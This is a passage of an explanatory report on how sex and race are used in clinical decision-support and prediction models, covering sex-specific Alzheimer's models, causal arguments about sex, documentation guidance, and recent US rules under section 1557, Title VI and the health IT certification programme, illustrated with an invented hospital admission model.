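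A second review of the same website, *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026), counted fewer tools. It found a sex or gender input in 84 of 821 tools in May 2025. The two teams probably differed over what counts as a separate tool and as a sex input, so their figures should not be combined. All 84 tools offered only two options. In 16 of them, the label did not match the options, nearly always because the label was "gender" and the options were "male" and "female". Many people use those words for gender, so the mismatches are better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

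Deb and colleagues' findings on sources are more useful. Of 70 original studies that explicitly mentioned sex or gender, 55 took it from health records and 13 asked the participants. The source seems better documented than it usually is for race, although citing a health record doesn't explain how whoever filled it in got the information.

### Sex-specific models of Alzheimer's disease

Some developers go beyond using sex as an input and train separate models for women and men. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) criticise such "pink" and "blue" algorithms, using three examples from research on Alzheimer's disease. They describe three harms, which are that the models hide disputes about what the evidence on sex shows, obscure social factors, and entrench a two-way division. These harms can occur even when developers make no claim about causes, because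 readers are likely to take a sex category as a self-evident biological explanation. Readers are likely to treat race the same way when they see it listed among the reasons for a prediction.

Using separate models for men and women can obscure a social factor. Suppose 10% of people with long schooling and 20% of people with short schooling develop dementia, regardless of sex. In an older generation, 60% of men and 30% of women had long schooling, so 14% of the men and 17% of the women develop dementia. Without data on schooling, the men's model predicts an average risk of 14% and the women's model 17%, and both are correct for that generation. In a later generation, 60% of both sexes had long schooling, so 14% of each develop dementia, but the women's model still predicts 17%.

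Other Alzheimer's researchers think the sexes differ enough to justify the split. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of brain imaging research, lists 29 machine learning studies, only three of which observed no effect of sex. However, these studies either checked an algorithm for unequal performance or used sex as a predictor, and both kinds of effect can have social causes. *Functional variants identify sex-specific genes and pathways in Alzheimer's Disease* offers evidence closer to biology. Its researchers analysed men and women separately and found genes that pointed to stress response in men and cell division in women. The genes improved risk prediction and altered the course of nerve damage in fruit flies. This is good evidence that the genes matter, but showing that a gene matters more in one sex requires a direct comparison between the sexes.

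Researchers often skip the direct comparison between women and men, as Albert and Delano note in the earlier version of their paper. Suppose a treatment improves a score by 10 points in women and 7 in men, each with a margin of error of 8. The result is statistically significant only in women, which can be mistaken for evidence of a sex difference. But the two results differ by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 11, which is too small a difference to show that the effect varies by sex. Comparing two separately trained models can lead to the same mistake, since an input may appear in one and not the other by chance.

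A single model can avoid much of this. *Alzheimer's 2030* recommends that developers encode biological sex, either by analysing the sexes separately or by modelling its interactions with genes and blood markers, and enter education, caring duties and use of health care as separate inputs. Including schooling in the model would remove the invented gap of 3 points. Ichikawa and colleagues ask for ethical norms and standards of evidence for using sex, which such a model could meet more easily than separate models for women and men.

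### Whether sex can be separated from its social meaning

Entering sex and schooling separately assumes that they are separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute this for sex and race alike. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that turned most people away. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the case with two equations:

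Department = f(sex)

Admission = g(sex, department)

The direct effect of sex, in mathematics for example, is then:

P(admitted | do(male), do(mathematics)) − P(admitted | do(female), do(mathematics))

Here "do" means that the researcher sets a value instead of observing it, as if everyone had to apply to mathematics and only the sex on the form varied. The calculation requires modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one equation without changing the other.

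Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the first equation describes part of what sex is. Because people regard mathematics as a male subject, being a woman includes not being expected to study it. If as many women as men applied, the social meaning of sex would be different, and there is no reason to assume that admissions staff would respond to it as before. They compare sex to being Catholic. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of it, so nobody can hold that belief constant and measure the effect of Catholicism alone.

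They also ask why anyone worries about the direct effect of sex. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but few would call for a law against it, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because so much else in society depends on sex. A model that reduces sex to a bodily trait with separate effects therefore leaves out the reason people worry about its direct effect.

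The same argument is a problem for VanderWeele and Robinson's reading of the race coefficient as the gap that would remain under equal socioeconomic circumstances, because race might mean something different if those circumstances were equal. At Halden Street, equal insurance could change how doctors regard group A, and the remaining gap might then differ from 4 points.

This objection is strong against predictions about a transformed society but, as with race, weaker against experiments on how nurses treat patients now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass and observe how people treat her. Their argument also concerns the wrong of discrimination, whereas a doctor who wants to know whether abdominal pain could come from an ovary is asking about an organ.

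### Where the parallel fails

Albert and Delano recommend an organ inventory, in which a hospital records which organs a patient has. Reminders about cervical screening, for example, should go to people with a cervix. That group includes some transgender men and excludes many women who have had a hysterectomy. With the inventory, software can send these reminders without using the sex field. Hormone levels and chromosomes can replace the sex field for other purposes.

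Race has no equivalent list, because no set of bodily measurements makes up a person's race. A test for one gene variant, or for cystatin C in the kidney equations, can only make race unnecessary in one formula. For something better than race, Lett and colleagues turn to measures of discrimination and segregation, which describe society. The alternatives to sex include measurements of the body. Albert and Delano also want researchers to measure gender roles and relations, and Delano (2023), in a summary of *Sex Trouble*, describes sex as a proxy for diet as well as for hormones and genes. Still, doctors can usually order a hormone test the same day, while exposure to racism has no test they can order.

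Nearly everyone recorded as female at birth was born with a uterus, and almost no one recorded as male was. No genetic or anatomical trait divides racial groups that sharply. A sex field is a very good proxy for the anatomy relevant to pregnancy or prostate cancer, though it fails for a small number of people. The sexes overlap a great deal in body weight, muscle and risk of dementia, so for these the sex field is a weaker proxy, more like the race field.

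A critic of race terms can consistently keep a sex term in some formulas, as the 2021 kidney equation does. The justification for each sex term has to be the size and source of the particular difference between the sexes. The general belief that sex is biological and race is social is too broad a reason, because it would justify every sex term on MDCalc, including those nobody has explained.

### Keeping sex or using the specific trait

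In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the lawyer and epidemiologist Katherine Goodman and colleagues argue for keeping sex as a variable in some clinical tools (summarised in Kotz, 2025, *Experts Propose New Framework for Evaluating Sex in Clinical Algorithms*). They worry that hospitals will harm patients by abandoning useful tools out of caution. They would keep sex if a tool is less accurate without it and the risks of men and women differ mainly for biological reasons. If the difference comes from stereotypes or unequal treatment, adjusting for sex can be unfair, and developers should ask whether it would penalise the sex that was already worse off.

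Neither including sex in a model nor leaving it out guarantees equal accuracy for men and women. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* warns that calculators without sex or race as inputs can still have very different consequences for different groups. In the same study, CHA2DS2-VASc, a stroke risk score that uses sex, performed worse for men.

Finding out why risks differ is difficult. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recorded cases were more often fatal in men, and many researchers assumed a biological cause. Boulicault and colleagues report that women were more likely to get tested even when they were not ill, partly because more of them worked in health care. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women catch the virus and 10 of each die. If tests find 500 of the men's infections and 800 of the women's, the recorded fatality rate is 2% for men and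 1.25% for women. A model trained on those records would predict a higher risk for men, and a developer applying Goodman and colleagues' rule could easily accept the difference as biological.

Some reported sex differences shrink on closer study but don't disappear. According to medical websites, female athletes tear the ACL, a knee ligament, at two to ten times the rate of men. Boulicault and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 studies that puts the ratio at 1.7, which they call much closer to parity. They are right, but 70% more injuries is still a large difference. A tool for team doctors that ignored it would serve women badly until someone had measured the training time and playing conditions that may explain it.

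The sleeping pill zolpidem is the best example for those who want to use the specific trait instead of sex. In 2013 the US drug regulator halved the recommended dose for women, who clear the drug more slowly. According to Boulicault and colleagues, the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for body weight, although that does not prove it is zero. If weight is what matters, a 90-kilogram woman should get a larger dose than a 60-kilogram man, but the rule gives her half his dose. Any clinic can weigh a patient. DiMarco, Zhao and Boulicault (2022), in *GenderSci Lab Examines the Tensions Between 'Sex as a Biological Variable' Mandates*, generalise this into "sex contextualism", which means studying whichever sex-related variables matter to the question instead of comparing all males with all females.

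One argument for the sex field is that it is nearly always filled in, while an organ inventory takes time and may be empty or out of date. Albert and Delano acknowledge this drawback and mention designs in which the software starts from strong defaults that staff can confirm or correct. For example, the software could list a cervix for a patient marked F until someone enters a hysterectomy. This seems better than either field alone, because it keeps the convenience of the proxy for most patients and lets the specific fact override it. No such default would be defensible for race, because there is no organ to infer from it.

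Halden Street could add pregnancy to its admission model, since triage staff often ask about it, and then test whether the sex field still improves the predictions. If it does, the hospital faces the same doubt about its label as it did with race. In MIMIC-IV, men's visits ended in admission more often than women's. Differences in illness probably explain some of that gap. If some of it comes from doctors taking men's symptoms more seriously, a model given the patient's sex will reproduce that bias and send fewer women's names to the bed managers.

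## What developers are asked to document and what the law requires

Suppose Halden Street keeps race out of its admission model and uses it only to check the model's errors. Staff who inherit the model in five years will need to know that and the reason for it. Several groups have published guidance, most of it voluntary, on what developers should document. US law adds some duties for hospitals and software companies, though the federal government narrowed those duties in 2026.

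### The National Academies' recommendations

In a 2025 report, the National Academies recommend that researchers decide at each stage of a study whether to use race and ethnicity, write down a scientific reason, and weigh the harms of both using them and leaving them out. Columbia Public Health counts nine recommendations in the report. The first seven are for researchers, and none is binding.

The most practical recommendation is that researchers define race and ethnicity in every paper and grant application that uses them, and explain which categories they used and why. They should report when the data were collected and whether people classified themselves or someone else did it. They should also disclose any merged categories, estimated values and likely bias. Very few of the epidemiology studies that Martinez and colleagues reviewed defined the terms.

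The National Academies are stricter about merging small groups than Lett and colleagues, who accept it in the main analysis if the sample is small. The National Academies oppose merging groups solely to gain statistical power, but allow it if the groups probably share the exposure under study. They also say researchers should not assign people to "Other" or "non-White" or draw conclusions about a leftover group. As a result, some groups will appear in a paper's description of the sample but not in its results. Reporting them this way is honest, but hospitals still have to decide how to treat patients from those groups.

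The way researchers classify multiracial people can change the results for other groups. The National Academies cite a study of men living with HIV in which the difference in stigma between Black and White men was statistically significant under some ways of classifying multiracial men but not others. If no scheme is clearly right, the National Academies suggest comparing the results of several.

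Developers should also report how well an algorithm or device works in different racial and ethnic groups, even if race is not an input. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, has no race setting. But in a University of Michigan study that the National Academies describe, it missed low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. If Halden Street's vital signs include oximeter readings, the readings its model receives for patients with dark skin may be too high. The relevant variable is skin colour, which researchers can measure directly, for example with the Monk scale.

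The advice on prediction is harder to follow. The report's summary warns against relying on an individual's race to predict health outcomes, but the National Academies also conclude that omitting race can have disadvantages and that removing it from clinical tools requires a thorough evaluation of the trade-offs. A developer who applied the warning to the breast cancer model would have dropped race and underpredicted advanced cancer in Black women. Evaluating the trade-offs would have exposed this problem, so the advice to evaluate them is the better guide for prediction models. In *Applying Race and Ethnicity in Health Disparities Research* (2025), speakers at a conference session on the report go further and see no use for race as a modifier in clinical formulas, which is hard to reconcile with the breast cancer results.

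### Points to consider at six stages

Were and colleagues wrote specifically for people who build, buy or regulate AI models. They list points to consider at each of six stages of a model's life. The table gives one point from each stage, with an invented response.

| Stage | Point to consider | What Halden Street could do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the model meets a pressing need of each racial group | Find out which patients wait longest for a bed |
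| Population | Whether the categories mean the same in other places and years | Note when the registration form changed |
| Data | Whether the source of the race data is reliable | Ask a sample of patients for their race again |
| Development | Which definition of fairness suits the task | Give priority to missed admissions, because those patients wait longer |
| Validation | Whether the model works in the setting where staff will use it | Run it for three months without showing anyone the flags |
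| Deployment | Whether performance changes over time | Recheck each group's error rates every six months |

For an admission model, the silent run at the validation stage may also be the hospital's last chance to compare predictions with decisions the model has not influenced. Once bed managers act on the flags, a flagged patient may be more likely to be admitted simply because a bed is ready.

As a general guideline, Were and colleagues would include race only if it can make a model fairer and the developers understand its role. Whether a model is fairer depends on the definition of fairness, and they acknowledge that no model can satisfy every definition at once. In Khor and colleagues' cancer study, adding race reduced some errors and increased others, so someone must decide which errors matter most before developers can apply the guideline. Were and colleagues also want models to "level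 up, and not level down", which is a reason not to help one group by making predictions worse for another. They also warn that forcing a model to produce equal results can hide unequal care.

### A documentation record for the admission model

Were and colleagues support "nutrition labels" for datasets, which summarise what a dataset contains, what is missing and how it compares with a trusted source. The STANDING Together project gives detailed advice on this kind of documentation. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) set out its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Some cover how people who compile datasets should describe a dataset's make-up and limitations. The rest cover how people who use the data should find and reduce bias that could worsen health inequalities.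 The project intends the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist.

A useful record can be short. This invented one uses Halden Street's 60,000 visits from 2025, of which 12,000 ended in admission.

| Question | Halden Street's entry |
|---|---|
| What does race stand for? | The category on the registration form. The developers do not treat it as a measure of biology, ancestry or exposure to racism. |
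| Who recorded it? | Clerks, by sight, until June 2023. Patients have chosen their own categories since then. |
| Which categories did the hospital merge? | It reduced 14 local codes to the five federal races of 1997. "Asian" includes Chinese and Hmong patients. A patient who ticks two races counts in both groups. |
| How much is missing? | 8.6% of visits: 3% of those that ended in admission and 10% of the others. The hospital did not estimate missing values. |
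| Is race an input? | No. The label is a clinician's decision, and race could help the model copy unequal treatment. ZIP code and insurance remain, and partly reveal race. |
| What is race used for? | Comparing calibration and false-negative rates. |
| Which groups were too small to test? | American Indian and Alaska Native patients (31 admissions) and Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients (12). |

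The second row limits which comparisons the hospital can make. Patients chose their own categories throughout 2025, so the latest check uses one measure of race. But if the false-negative rate for Black patients differs from the 2022 rate, part of the difference may come from the new way of recording race. The mixed training data would be a bigger problem if the developers wanted to make race an input.

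Missing race data affect the calibration check more than the false-negative rate. The false-negative rate uses only admitted patients, just 3% of whom have no recorded race, while calibration also includes discharged patients, 10% of whom have none. If the model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% chance of admission, 200 are admitted and 800 go home. Excluding those with no recorded race leaves 194 admitted and 720 discharged, an admission rate of 21.2%, so the model wrongly appears to underestimate risk by 1.2 percentage points. If race is missing more often for discharged patients in one group than in another, the check could show a racial gap in calibration that does not exist.

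For the last row, the hospital needs to set a minimum number of admissions. With 100 admissions and a false-negative rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 31 admissions it is about 16 points, so if the measured rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. Halden Street sets its minimum at 100, but a hospital willing to accept wider margins could choose a lower number.

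### The duty to check clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care.

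The provision on *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits a hospital from discriminating through these tools. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools have inputs that measure race or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the effective date.

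These duties apply to any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper (2024). Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists equations, flowcharts, calculators and risk assessments among the tools covered. It also lists software for managing the use of services, so Halden Street would be safer to assume that the rule applies to its model, although the hospital could argue that the model only helps managers to plan beds and has no role in patient care.

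Deleting race from a model does not end the duty to check it. Halden Street's model would still use age and sex, which are also protected traits, and the race-free kidney equation uses both too. A hospital that takes the rule literally will have a long list of tools to review. An X-ray model that receives only an image might not be on the list, even though such models can learn to detect race. The hospital still must not discriminate through that model, but it has no specific duty to look for the risk.

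In a letter about AI, HHS explained that the rule does not prescribe how hospitals should identify risks. This suits a small clinic with few tools, but it leaves hospitals unsure how much effort is enough. A dated record like Halden Street's would at least be evidence that the hospital had tried.

The duty to check tools that use race is still in force. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity on 22 October 2025. HHS (2026) confirmed in June that it cannot enforce those provisions and that the rule's other provisions remain in force. In July, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still listed the 2024 rule as the source of its section 1557 regulations (*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*).

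### Unintended discrimination under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS's regulations under Title VI used to cover disparate impact, where a policy has a discriminatory effect that nobody intended. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it had ended liability for disparate impact under these regulations, effective immediately.

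The change matters for models because few developers intend to discriminate. In the first worked example, Halden Street's model missed a much larger share of admissions among Black patients than among White patients. Under the old regulations, HHS could have treated an unjustified gap like this as a violation without showing intent. It now needs evidence of intent, though it will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence.

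HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the law Congress passed and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to balance their numbers. Critics can reply that a model that overlooks a patient does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge concludes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that people with disparate impact complaints are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI". They already depended on the government to act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

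HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give race special consideration in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Hospitals may therefore be more cautious about using race to direct extra care to a high-risk group, even where good evidence supports doing so.

LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI. But section 1557 bans racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unintended effects no longer count as discrimination under section 1557 either. The rule separately requires hospitals to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use a protected trait as an input, so they still have a reason to measure error rates by race.

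### The repeal of model cards

A hospital can examine a model it built itself, but it usually knows much less about one that came with its records software. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply as part of certified software. The government calls this disclosure a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, such as who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Companies also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule would cover a sepsis alert built into Halden Street's software, but not its home-made model.

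In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, proposed abolishing model cards. The same proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). In October 2026, ONC decided to remove 14, a result that Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes as much less sweeping than the proposal. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC still abolished model cards.

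As of early December 2026, the repeal is final but not yet in effect. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC says the whole package would reduce costs and give developers more time for what hospitals need. For model cards in particular, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it, so there had been little time to demonstrate any. Clinical utility is also a narrow test. Disclosure does cost money, and a busy doctor may never open the card, but the card can still be useful to the people who choose which software to buy.

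The repeal also makes the section 1557 duty harder to carry out. Halden Street must still try to find out which of its tools use race, but the company that supplies the sepsis alert will no longer have to provide a model card. The hospital can ask for the same facts in its contract, and Runquist provides sample clauses and a checklist to complete before buying. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Were and colleagues note that institutions serving disadvantaged patients are already less likely to have the staff and money to monitor models, so the loss of a standard disclosure may affect them most. Runquist suggests a tiered approach for these hospitals.

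### A British comparison

In England, the debate in 2026 has been about what new rules for AI in health care should contain. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) announced a paper based on a national discussion in July. It came out on 11 September, to coincide with a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in health care. The Observatory, an independent organisation, wants the health service to involve patients from diverse communities before it settles on a tool.

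Neither the US duty to check inputs nor the model card requires developers to consult patients. The National Academies recommend it, and advise researchers to work with communities from the time they form a hypothesis. At Halden Street, patients might have questioned the label sooner than the developers did, since some of them will remember being sent home when they needed a bed. But the Observatory's call is advice, so no one is obliged to consult patients or act on what they say.

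### Whether guidance changes practice

The best evidence on voluntary guidance is discouraging. In Martinez and colleagues' review, reporting of race barely changed despite the journals' guidelines. The National Academies also cite a review of 414 pediatric clinical practice guidelines, which found that 30% used race or ethnicity, often in harmful ways. The newer guides date from 2025, so it is too early to judge their effect on published models.

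Binding rules have worked better in at least one case, the US transplant network's order to restore waiting time lost to race-based kidney formulas. But that rule was unusually easy to enforce because it covered one set of formulas and one threshold, and the network controlled the waiting list. A requirement to "explain the use of race" is much vaguer, and a developer could satisfy it with a sentence copied from an earlier paper.

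Researchers could test the effect of documentation more directly if a journal began requiring a record for prediction models. They could compare papers from before and after the change, as Martinez and colleagues did across their five periods. They would also need to find out whether the record led anyone to fix a label, collect better data or abandon a model, because Halden Street's patients would not benefit from a completed table if nobody looked at the missed admissions.
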